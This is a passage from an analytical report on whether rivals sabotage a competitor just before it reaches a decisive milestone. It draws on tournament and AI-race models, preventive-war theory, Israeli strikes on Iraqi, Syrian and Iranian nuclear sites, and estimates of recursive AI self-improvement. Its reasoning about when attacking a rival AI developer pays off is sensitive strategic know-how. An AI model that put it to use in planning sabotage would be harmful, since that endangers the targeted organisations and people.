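Late selection puts more of the money into the second period, so the able employee has more to lose by standing out early. Working in the first period would raise his chance of the first prize from 50% to 64%, a net gain of 0.4. But four times in five his rival is less able and would respond with sabotage, cutting his chance of the second prize from 64% to 60%. The expected loss of 0.48 exceeds the gain, so he does nothing and produces 3 like everyone else. In the second period, a less able employee still thinks his rival is probably no better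 than he is. Sabotaging an equal has no advantage over working, so he works.

According to Ishida, fast track suits industries that depend on a few exceptional people, such as software and fashion, while late selection suits car manufacturing, where everyone has to do careful work. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2006, Ishida uses this to explain why American firms often pick out promising managers early and many Japanese firms wait 10 to 15 years, and quotes the common Japanese saying that a tall tree catches much wind. Late selection fails if most employees are likely to be capable, because a less capable one then expects a strong rival whatever he sees.

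In a race between companies or states, nobody sets the prizes to prevent sabotage. A race to a decisive milestone offers small rewards early and a very large one at the end, much like late selection. The model therefore suggests that the threat of sabotage could slow the strongest competitor even if no attack ever took place. But a competitor that idles early in a race loses ground, whereas the employees in Ishida's model carry no progress into the second period. Those employees can also hide their strength only by producing less, because their output is always visible, while a secretive laboratory can work at full speed and keep the results to itself.

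Ishida also points out that able employees might show their ability anyway if another firm would then hire them. AI companies have similar reasons to show what they can do, because doing so attracts customers, investors and staff.

### Hiding the ranking

An organiser may be able to hide the ranking without reducing effort. Gürtler, Münster and Nieken (2013), in *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage*, show that an open ranking weakens the incentive to work early, because leaders attract more sabotage, and that concealing interim results restores it. They also offer experimental evidence that concealment increases productive effort.

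The three-player contest from Gürtler and Münster's earlier paper shows how large the effect can be. The prize is 180 and each attack costs 9. Suppose players can attack only in the final round, and one player works in the first round while the others do nothing. If everyone sees the resulting lead, both rivals attack and the leader can expect 0. If nobody sees it, the rivals think all three are level and choose their targets at random, and the leader can expect 103.5. A player that does nothing can expect 51, so a player benefits from working early only if its rivals can't see the lead.

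All three players face the same choice, so they all work in the first round when positions are hidden. A player that held back alone could expect only 15. They then start the final round level, each having moved forward a step, and each can still expect 51. Hiding positions therefore benefits whoever wants the work done, but not the players as a group.

Secrecy is less stable in a race without an organiser, because each competitor decides for itself what to reveal. In the example, each trailing player could actually expect only about 25 with the lead hidden, compared with 81 if positions were visible, so the trailing players want to expose the leader. If each can prove that it has made no progress, the leader's silence reveals its lead, because a player that was not ahead would have offered proof too.

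A leader's silence reveals less about its progress when laggards can't prove their own lack of progress. Such proof is probably very hard for an AI developer. A company can demonstrate what its best public model does, but it can't easily show that it has no better model in reserve.

Contestants can also learn from silence when the organiser cannot commit to a disclosure policy in advance. In Gürtler and Harbring's model of feedback in tournaments, which has some experimental support, such an organiser reveals interim results if the performances are not too different. Contestants who hear nothing can then infer that the gap is large. Where sabotage is possible, an organiser who did this would publish the ranking just when the lead is small enough for rivals to erase.

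### The benefit of a visible lead

A leader that hides its progress also loses the chance to discourage its rivals. The lottery race from the earlier sections gives a rough idea of what a leader gains or loses by disclosing a breakthrough, a choice that the firms in Kim and Poggi's model also face.

Suppose the leader has one step left and the laggard two. If the laggard knows this, it spends 0.05 of the prize on the next battle, and the leader's position is worth 0.67. If the laggard instead believes that both have two steps left, it spends 0.16. The leader then has to fight harder, and its position is worth only 0.46, even if the laggard learns the truth right after the battle. Secrecy therefore lowers the value of the leader's position by about a fifth of the prize.

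If the laggard sees the lead and destroys the step the leader has completed, the leader's position falls from 0.67 to 0.18. Assuming the laggard would attack only if it knew about the lead, the leader should reveal its lead if the chance of provoking an attack is below about 43%.

The laggard gains 0.16 from this attack, so the leader can safely reveal its lead if attacking costs more than that. A laggard two steps behind gains so little that almost any cost would deter it, so a leader far in front can usually reveal its lead safely. A leader has the most reason to keep quiet when it is narrowly ahead of a rival that can attack at low cost.

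The laboratory evidence weakens the case for showing a lead. People who fall behind keep competing much more than theory predicts, so a leader that reveals its progress may discourage its rivals less than it hopes and still provoke sabotage.

### Seeing a rival stop

Openness may matter more when winning the race is dangerous. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology that could cause a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm can stop but can't restart. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would prefer to stop if the other did too. Neither firm can sabotage the other, and transparency is how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped.

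If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the technology never goes beyond the point where a firm would stop if its rival already had. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too. If the rival learns of the stop only after a delay, it keeps going in the meantime, taking profits from the firm that stopped and adding to the danger for both. When the delay is long enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, though there are still other equilibria in which both firms stop.

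In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the hazard of disaster is 1 per period, so a race in which neither firm stops would last one period on average. If each firm is sure that the other is rational, racing until disaster is an equilibrium only when news of a stop takes more than 15 periods to arrive. With a hazard of 0.6, their formula lowers this limit to 7 periods. Firms therefore need less transparency to avoid racing until disaster when the technology is more dangerous. When the news is fast enough, they always stop eventually, although each would like the other to stop first. They may go past the safe stopping point, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to the delay in the news.

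Trust complicates the effect of transparency. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and fears that otherwise the rival will never stop. The next table applies Fudenberg and Koh's results to this case, keeping the other numbers from their example.

| Average delay before a firm sees its rival stop | What happens if both firms are in fact rational |
|---|---|
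| 3 periods | Either both stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| 1 period | Both race until disaster |
| Half a period | Both race until disaster at most 90% of the time |
| Almost none | Both race until disaster at most 30% of the time |

Shortening the delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped from three periods to one makes things worse because it makes waiting more attractive. Suppose the firms expect each other to stop on the same date. A suspicious firm can keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and waiting is less risky when the proof arrives sooner. Both firms reason this way, so neither stops. Stopping first and counting on a rational rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when the news arrives even faster.

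These results are about seeing whether a rival has stopped, whereas a saboteur wants to know how close its rival is to winning. A company could in principle show that it has stopped training new AI models without showing how good its latest one is. So both kinds of race model could be right, because they are about different pieces of information.

### The lag between internal and public models

AI companies usually have better models in their laboratories than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh study this gap in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They assume that firms can slow development and speed it up again, that safety research advances at a steady speed, and that disaster becomes possible when the most advanced released model is ahead of that research. Two firms can avoid the risk by developing only as fast as safety research allows. But each firm sees its rival's models only on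 release, a fixed time after the rival has built them.

A firm that breaks away can therefore race unseen until its first faster model comes out. The rival then starts racing too, but it can't go faster than the leader, so the lead is permanent. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, a 20-month lag before that release gives the firm that broke away a lead of ten months of full-speed development. A longer lag makes breaking away more tempting.

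The table shows how long the lag can be before restraint breaks down, under one set of assumptions. Developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 50% a year and lowers its rival's at 40% a year. Firms discount future profits at 20% a year, and the hazard of disaster is the same whenever released models are ahead of safety.

| Hazard of disaster, per year | Longest lag at which both firms can hold back |
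|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | 4 months |
| 10% | 20 months |
| 15% | 3 years and 8 months |
| 25% or more | Any |

If the hazard is below 5%, both firms prefer racing to restraint, so better information doesn't help. At 25% or more, the danger alone deters cheating. Between those levels, better information deters cheating, and it matters most when the hazard is just high enough to make restraint attractive.

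Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release. They suggest an "embedded evaluator", an outside organisation such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) that follows the research inside a company. This would shorten or remove the lag.

The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can respond to cheating only by racing. If they could also sabotage a rival, a shorter detection lag would make cheating less attractive, so there would be fewer leads to attack. But rivals would also discover any lead while it was still small, when sabotage can most easily undo it. A long lag might keep a lead hidden until it was out of reach, and a rival that knew this would have a reason to act earlier, on suspicion alone. These effects on sabotage are an inference, since the paper mentions sabotage only when discussing other people's proposals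 for US-China cooperation.

### Whom an AI developer tells

In September 2026 two leading AI developers published measures of how far they had automated their own research, Anthropic in its R&D Automation Index and OpenAI in *Research acceleration*. Rivals may learn something from such figures about how close a company is to a decisive milestone. None of the models above covers these publications, and any link between them and sabotage is an inference.

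A published progress figure reaches every rival at once, which matters if attacks cost little. In the earlier section's race with one leader and two laggards, suppose that an attack costs 10% of the prize and that laggards attack only if they know about the lead. The leader wins about 24% of the time if both laggards know, but 33% of the time if only one knows, even though that laggard is certain to attack.

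Public figures are also easy to doubt, because a company might exaggerate its progress to impress investors or discourage competitors, or play it down to avoid attention. To time an attack, a laggard would need to know how many steps the leader has left before the milestone, and the share of work that is automated doesn't measure that. A rival that already has good intelligence on the company would probably learn little from the published number.

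A developer that is not close to the milestone may protect itself by credibly publishing its progress. Suppose a company has two steps left, and its rival has either one or five. The company can set the rival back one step, but only now, at a cost of 10% of the prize. Each side is equally likely to take each later step. The attack raises the company's chance of winning by 25 percentage points if the rival has one step left, and by fewer than 5 if the rival has five. The company should therefore attack if it thinks there is more than a 26% chance that the rival has one step left. If the rival actually has five left but has kept this secret, the company might attack when it would not have done so had it known.

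Publication may also delay an attack on a real leader. If the leader doesn't publish its progress, a laggard might miss the decisive moment, so it has a reason to strike early.

Telling a rival directly would do most to support restraint, and the rival may not need to know much. In Fudenberg and Koh's strategy for intermediate hazards, a firm keeps to the safe speed until it has evidence that its rival has exceeded that speed, and then races. This response doesn't depend on how far the rival has got. An embedded evaluator could therefore confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed speed without publishing anything about its capabilities. This would work only if rivals trusted the evaluator and it had access to all of the company's research, including any project the company wanted to keep secret.

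A leader could give a regulator much more detail than it would give a rival, and this would not help a saboteur if the regulator kept the information secret. But confidential disclosure wouldn't discourage competitors, and it would support restraint only if the regulator quickly told them when someone broke the agreement. The information could also leak from the regulator.

Two companies in the same country can report to the same regulator, but the United States and China have no regulator in common. Neither government learns what the other country's companies tell their own government in confidence. An evaluator that both governments trusted could fill this gap, but its warnings might provoke sabotage as well as a faster race, because under MAIM, evidence that a rival is bidding for dominance is a reason to sabotage it.

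## Have states struck rival weapons programmes just before they succeeded?

Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Both reactors were close to starting up, but neither country was close to having a nuclear weapon. In other cases, such as China in the early 1960s, a weapon did look close, and rivals considered attacking but held back. The record therefore only partly supports the idea that states attack just before a decisive milestone. They seem to care more about striking before the target becomes too hard to hit, which can happen years before the weapon is ready.

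Nuclear programmes are the closest historical case of such a race. They advance in stages over many years, other states can disrupt them along the way, and a finished bomb changes what rivals dare to do. Political scientists call an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger a preventive attack, and they have their own theory of when one is worthwhile.

### Why a promise of restraint isn't enough

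War destroys things that both sides value, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explain why they can fail to settle when one state is about to become much stronger. The rising state can promise not to exploit its new strength, but nothing will make it keep the promise later.

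Suppose two states dispute a territory that will yield 30 over the next few years and 70 after that. One of them, the rising state, will have a bomb by the start of the later period. If its rival fights now, the rival has a 70% chance of winning the territory. Each side loses 10 by fighting, so the rival can expect 60 and the rising state 20. Both would do better with a permanent split that gave the rival 70 and the rising state 30.

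But once the rising state has the bomb, its rival would win a war only 20% of the time. The rising state could then expect 46 from fighting over the remaining 70, compared with 21 under the agreement, so it would demand new terms. It could offer its rival as little as 4, which is all the rival could expect from a war. Even if the rising state gave its rival everything in the first few years, the rival would get only 34 in total, so the rival attacks now.

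Only a large and rapid shift in power has this effect. If the rival's chance of winning fell from 70% to 60%, concessions in the early years could make up for the loss. The theory predicts an attack before the shift and none afterwards, but not how long before. Like a laggard that can save its strike for later, a state that can see the shift coming loses little by waiting, and something may make war unnecessary in the meantime.

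Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes Debs and Monteiro's (2014) argument that shifts in power large and rapid enough to risk war almost always come from a decision to build new military capabilities, and rarely from economic growth alone. In the 1980s, for example, Japan and Germany were growing quickly compared with the United States, but neither built a powerful military or nuclear weapons.

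If a state can choose whether to shift the balance of power, the threat of attack can deter it from doing so. In Debs and Monteiro's model, peace holds when states can see what their rivals are building. When a state can build in secret, its rival may attack without conclusive proof, and may attack a state that was building nothing. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In this model, the timing of an attack depends on suspicion, which may not follow the programme's real progress.

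Schram (2021), in *Hassling*, adds the option of low-level attacks that slow a rising state's growth without starting a war. In the example above, suppose the rival could keep its later chance of winning at 65% by spending 5 on such attacks. Avoiding war would then be worth up to 60.5 to the rival, slightly more than fighting. Like any slowdown, the attacks have to begin well before the shift.

### Waiting until success looks near

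Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, make the most direct prediction about timing. In their model, one state works on a bomb while another tracks its progress imperfectly. If the two can't agree on a deal, the watching state waits until the bomb seems imminent and then attacks. Sometimes it discovers the progress too late to stop the bomb, and sometimes it attacks a programme that is less advanced than it believed. Bas and Coe prove in an appendix that war does not occur in the model once the bomb exists, because the two states settle on terms that reflect the new balance.

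A small example made for this report shows how the quality of intelligence changes the timing of strikes. Half of all programmes fail before they reach the final stage. In each year of the final stage, the watching state may discover what is happening and strike. If it doesn't, the programme has a 25% chance of producing a bomb that year. A strike always ends the programme but reduces the watching state's payoff by 25, while a rival's bomb reduces it by 100.

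| Yearly chance of discovering the final stage | Chance that a programme in that stage produces a bomb | Average loss from waiting | Loss from striking at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14% | 18 | 25 |
| 30% | 37% | 26 | 25 |

The state with better intelligence waits, while the one with worse intelligence strikes at the start. Slowing the final stage also makes waiting more attractive. If the yearly chance of a bomb falls from 25% to 10%, even the poorly informed state loses only about 20 by waiting.

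This may help explain Bas and Coe's surprising conclusion that better monitoring or delays to a programme can encourage other countries to seek the bomb. A country has no reason to start a programme if it expects to be attacked at the outset, but it has some chance of succeeding if its rival watches and waits. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* lists sabotage among the policies that could backfire in this way.

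A programme that nears success may also end in an agreement. In separate work, Bas and Coe find that deals are most likely either when a programme is rudimentary or when others believe it is close to success. The late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and continue its programme. If they are right, there will be no attack at many of the moments when one looks most likely.

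### Who attacks, and how near the bomb

The largest body of evidence is more informative about who attacks than about when. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do either if they had been in violent conflict with the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policy interests diverged.

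The estimated effect of earlier conflict is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Fox and colleagues got the same figure in 2020 when they reran the analysis with the original data and code. This confirms the calculation, but it did not test how Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases.

In a 2009 version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that neither likely retaliation nor international condemnation deters attackers, but individual cases suggest otherwise. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because it feared the military consequences, and that India called off an attack on Pakistan partly because it feared condemnation. Both findings can hold if such fears rarely stop a state from considering an attack but often stop it from carrying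 one out. A measure that combines attacks with serious plans would hide this difference.

A history of conflict changes slowly, so it can't explain why an attack comes in one year and not the next. Sobek, Foster and Robison compare states at different stages of developing nuclear weapons. The closer a state gets to having them, the greater its risk of being attacked, especially over territory. Once it has them, the risk falls sharply, though not below that of states without a nuclear programme. The theory predicts this pattern, but the study counts military conflicts of all kinds, including border clashes that may have nothing to do with the nuclear programme.

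States attacked nuclear facilities 16 times between 1942 and 2007, mostly during wars. A state already at war has incurred much of the political damage that a strike would bring, so wartime cases are weaker evidence of when a state would choose to start a conflict. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) note in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that only two peacetime strikes, against Iraq and Syria, had taken place by January 2012.

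### Iraq, 1981

France agreed in 1975 to supply Iraq with a research reactor, usually called Osirak. *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) describes the reactor as part of Iraq's effort to acquire a bomb. Reactors can produce plutonium, one of the two materials used in nuclear weapons, and Iraq had hoped for a type that produced much more.

Israel began with low-level disruption. Its agents damaged the reactor's cores in France in April 1979 and may have killed engineers working for the Iraqi programme. Iran bombed the reactor in September 1980, soon after Iraq invaded, but did little damage. Israel destroyed it on 7 June 1981, before it had operated. This sequence fits Schram's idea that states try disruption before war, but it also shows that disruption may only postpone the decision whether to attack.

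Israel explained the timing of its attack in a statement circulated by the United Nations. It said its sources expected the reactor to start up at the beginning of July or September 1981. After that, Israel said, bombing the reactor would have spread lethal radioactive fallout over Baghdad, so no Israeli government could have considered it. Richard Wilson, a physicist who inspected the ruined reactor in December 1982, disputed the claim about fallout. If Israeli leaders believed the claim, though, their deadline for attacking was the reactor's start-up, an earlier milestone than the bomb itself.

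How much later depends on whose estimate we use. Reiter gives several estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have produced in a year. The most advanced bomb designs, which Iraq may not have been able to build, need about 5 kg of plutonium.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to produce 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
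| Iraq | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

All these figures assume that nobody stopped Iraq from diverting the plutonium. The US Congressional Research Service thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to get enough plutonium for one bomb, even if it escaped every inspection. Iraq would also have had to design a working weapon, which it had not managed by 1991. So Israel struck weeks or months before the reactor was due to start, but probably many years before Iraq could have had a bomb.

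### Syria and Iran

The Syrian reactor was even closer to starting. American intelligence officials said in the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) that Syria had built it to produce plutonium. According to AFP's *Syrian reactor was almost operational* (2008), they said it was complete and could have started at any time, although it had no fuel yet. Another official told The Washington Times (2008) that it still needed significant testing. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said the attack of 6 September 2007 had damaged the reactor beyond repair.

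A bomb was much further off. The Washington Times reported that the site had no plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and the reactor could not have supplied a weapon without one. Democracy Now!'s *Admin Shares Intel on Alleged Syrian Nuke Site* (2008) cited a report that American intelligence had low confidence that the site belonged to a Syrian nuclear programme. Syria denied that the site was a reactor, and President Assad called it a military site under construction, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*.

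Fuhrmann says that neither Iraq nor Syria was on the verge of building a weapon when Israel struck. He stresses that each programme depended on one main facility, so destroying it was enough to cause a delay. He lists six important sites in Iran. An attack with an independent 90% chance of destroying each one would destroy all six only 53% of the time. A programme that spreads to more sites as it grows can therefore become too hard to destroy even before it succeeds.

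Iran enriches uranium, the other main route to a bomb. In 2007 American intelligence judged that Iran had stopped designing weapons in 2003 but might be able to produce enough uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015. The Stuxnet worm struck around the start of that period and, as described earlier, delayed Iran only briefly. Iran still had no bomb in 2025, which suggests that Stuxnet did not come just before a decisive success.

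Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could have had a weapon within a year, or even a few months. In March, the American director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building one. Both could have been right, because Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium that needed only a little more enrichment for use in weapons, but might never have decided to build a bomb. This case best fits a late strike, but only if Israel's estimate was right.

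Fuhrmann and Kreps argued in 2012 that an attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage implied. Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war, and they thought a strike was unlikely to work, partly because Iran had the expertise to rebuild quickly. In 2024 the two countries openly attacked each other's territory for the first time, so by 2025 they had the kind of conflict that usually comes before such strikes. Early American estimates of how far the 2025 bombing had set Iran back ranged from a few months to two years.

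### Did the raid on Osirak delay Iraq?

Before the raid, Israeli officials expected it to set Iraq back by several months, or several years at most, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel marks 40 years since famed raid that destroyed Iraq's would-be nuclear* (2021). The head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Sagi, opposed the attack and doubted that such a delay was worth the risk. Afterwards, Israel claimed a delay of at least a decade, according to an article from the University of Southern California's Dornsife college. Ehud Barak, a former prime minister, later spoke of up to 15 years.

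Reiter argues that the raid did not delay Iraq substantially, because Iraq could not have used the reactor to make a bomb without being noticed. Diverting enough plutonium would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked there every day, and international inspectors would have visited regularly. Extra fuel use would also have alerted France, which supplied the fuel and could have cut it off.

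Jeremy Tamsett defends the raid by arguing that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved extremely difficult. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumes the reactor could produce 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times even the Israeli estimate. He adds that Iraq made real progress with enrichment. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and the equipment to make more. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the leading Iraqi physicist, expected Iraq to have enough material for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

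Kenneth Pollack, a former American official, argues more modestly that even a short delay from the raid was enough, because the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped Iraq for good. An attacker may need to gain only enough time for something else to end the programme. But Reiter argues that even without the raid, unsolved weapon design problems would have kept Iraq from having a bomb by 1991.

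The evidence that the raid provoked a larger secret effort is stronger. Saddam Hussein released Jafar from detention in September 1981 and put him to work on a bomb. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq also kept the programme secret, while letting inspectors confirm that Osirak was in ruins. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, checked Reiter's sources for Arms Control Wonk (2005) and agreed with him.

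Some of this growth may not have been a response to the raid. Iraq was already at war with Iran, and by Reiter's own account Saddam had ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. Some of the evidence comes from the memoirs of Iraqi scientists, who contradict one another. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on newer Iraqi sources, concludes that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route. By its account, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon a decade later, despite gross inefficiency.

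Such a backlash matters more when the strike comes early, because the target has longer to benefit from its greater determination. Suppose a programme has ten years of work left and an attack adds five. If the country responds by working more than one and a half times as fast, it will finish sooner than if nobody had attacked. If the programme had only two years left, the country would have to work more than three and a half times as fast to overcome the same delay.

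But an early strike may also do more damage, because the programme is less spread out. Among the 16 attacks up to 2007, those that delayed the target came well before a bomb was imminent, and the delays were modest. American bombing in 1991 missed many targets in a more advanced Iraqi programme, partly because the United States didn't know some of the facilities existed. Attackers must therefore choose between striking while the programme is easy to damage and striking when the target has little time left to recover.

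### Attackers that were already ahead

Israel is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons by 1981, and it was ahead of Iraq and Syria in the race for a bomb. Its raids were therefore attempts to remove a laggard, much like the early attacks by joint leaders in Gürtler and Münster's model. The raids may tell us little about when a laggard would attack a leader, because a laggard has to worry about retaliation. A state that already has the weapon can strike early just because its rival is weak.

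Laggards have mostly planned attacks without carrying them out, and none of the following cases is a successful strike on a leader about to finish. In 1967 Egypt planned to destroy Dimona, the centre of Israel's nuclear programme, but did not. Pakistan considered attacking Indian nuclear sites in 1984, ten years after India had tested a nuclear device. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during the 1991 war, but they landed far from it, and Israel had long had the bomb by then.

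### The attacks that are missing from the record

Fuhrmann's survey describes many attacks that states considered but never carried out. President Kennedy considered bombing China's nuclear facilities, but China tested its first bomb in 1964. The Soviet Union detected apparent preparations for a South African nuclear test in the 1970s and unsuccessfully asked the United States to help it attack. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute. In 1994 the United States prepared to risk war with North Korea, but the crisis ended in an agreement. The American general Gary Luck warned that if the United States bombed North Korea's facilities, the North would invade the South.

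We know about these plans because officials later described them or historians found the papers. Other states must have considered attacks and left no trace. The record also omits countries that never began a programme because they expected to be attacked, so it understates how well the threat of attack deters weapons programmes.

Secret sabotage is probably missing from the list of known cases more often than bombing is. A country can't easily hide a destroyed reactor, but it may never learn that a series of faulty parts was sabotage. If slow disruption often goes unnoticed, the known cases exaggerate how often states attack late and in the open.

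Comparing the number of early and late attacks can also mislead. Suppose rivals attack one of the 20 programmes that reach an early stage and one of the four that reach the final stage. The counts are equal, but the risk of attack is 5% at the early stage and 25% at the final stage. Sobek and colleagues avoid this error by comparing states that were attacked with states that were not. A list of famous raids can't correct for it. Peacetime strikes are also so rare that one newly discovered case could change the pattern considerably.

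Public claims about timing are unreliable too, because an attacker that has just broken international law wants others to believe that the danger was imminent. Israel's estimate of Osirak's plutonium was twice the French one and eight times the CIA's. But a government may sincerely believe the worst estimate and act on it. Bas and Coe therefore use both intelligence estimates and actual progress to explain how nuclear crises end, and find that the two together account for most cases.

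## Does disruption stop working once AI research is automated?

Automating AI research would not by itself protect a leader from disruption, because the leader would still need chips, electricity and data centres, and losing some of them would slow it down. But if AI improved itself fast enough, such an attack would lose most of its value months before the leader finished, when the lead might still look small. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research is "not currently strong enough" to keep progress accelerating by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

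### How better AI makes better AI

People call automated research the decisive milestone because AI could then speed up its own development. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would certainly follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the improvement can come from a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, as long as each round of improvements helps produce the next, so no single program has to rewrite itself.

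Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the feedback with AI researchers that write papers. In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows here because ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows.

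If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in six weeks. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and in theory any number of doublings fits into eight months. Ideas still get harder to find, because each doubling takes more papers than the last. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same point about technology in general, that progress can speed up while each improvement takes more work, if the capacity to do the work grows faster than the work required.

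### The condition for progress to speed up

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. For efficiency to double once, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers share it. Compared with the previous doubling, the time it takes is

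2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

When r is greater than 1, this is less than 1, so progress speeds up. With r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes 4 months, the second takes 2.8 and the third takes 2. If nothing else limits progress, all the doublings together take 4/(1 − 0.71), or about 14 months.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the first six doublings | Time for all doublings |
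|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 57 months | No limit |
| 1 | 1 | 24 months | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 18 months | 37 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 12 months | 14 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 10 months | 11 months |

Six doublings make the software 64 times as efficient. Nobody expects the doublings to continue forever, because there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches that limit, but they see no reason for it to be just above the level of the first systems that can automate research.

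Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took a month, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year even with r at 0.7. A rival could easily mistake that for an explosion.

### Estimates of r

Before AI takes over the research, we can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collect several such estimates, most of them by the research organisation Epoch AI.

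| Type of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

These are rough figures. The one for image recognition could plausibly be anything from 0.8 to 2.4, and it uses the number of people publishing in the field as a proxy for research effort. It also describes how efficiently AI systems can be trained, whereas the number of AI researchers that a set of chips can support depends on how efficiently those systems can be run. The chess, logic and linear programming software mostly doesn't use the methods behind today's AI. The last figure comes from dividing a typical improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the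 number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

Eth and Davidson think the true value for AI is higher than most of these estimates, which leave out improvements made after a model's main training and those that let it do entirely new things. Their best guess is between 1 and 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers kept getting more chips, which may have made many of their discoveries possible. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2, all the doublings together take 14 months. So the range includes both a quick stall and an explosion. They put the chance of an explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming the number of chips stays the same and people don't deliberately slow progress.

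Cunningham and colleagues use a similar measure, the "return to research". They estimate it at about 1, which is the borderline, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

### Experiments and training time

More AI researchers would help little if they spent their time waiting for chips to test their ideas. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments in 2024 and the rest for final training runs. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

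Training a new model also takes time, often months. If the first training run after automation lasts two months and each later one is 10% shorter, any number of runs fit into 20 months. If each is 25% shorter, they fit into eight months. Eth and Davidson conclude that training would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. But shortening the runs uses up some of the efficiency gains, so progress accelerates less than the formula suggests.

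The formula also assumes that ten researchers achieve as much in a month as one does in ten months. In practice, some would duplicate each other's work, and some problems can't be solved until others are. These limits make r matter less and bring both explosions and stalls closer to steady growth. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that such limits could delay an explosion even after AI has taken over the research.

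### A lead that widens by itself

Suppose a laggard automates its research three months after the leader and then follows exactly the same path. Each takes four months to double its software's efficiency for the first time. The table shows how many times as efficient the leader's software is as the laggard's at two moments.

| r | When the laggard automates its research | Nine months later |
|---|---|---|
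| 0.7 | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 1.6 times | 8 times |

If r is below 1, the laggard catches up without any special effort. If r is 2, a small lead grows large even if the leader does nothing to hold the laggard back. Cunningham and colleagues warn of the same effect, in which small differences in skill between companies or states become large differences in power.

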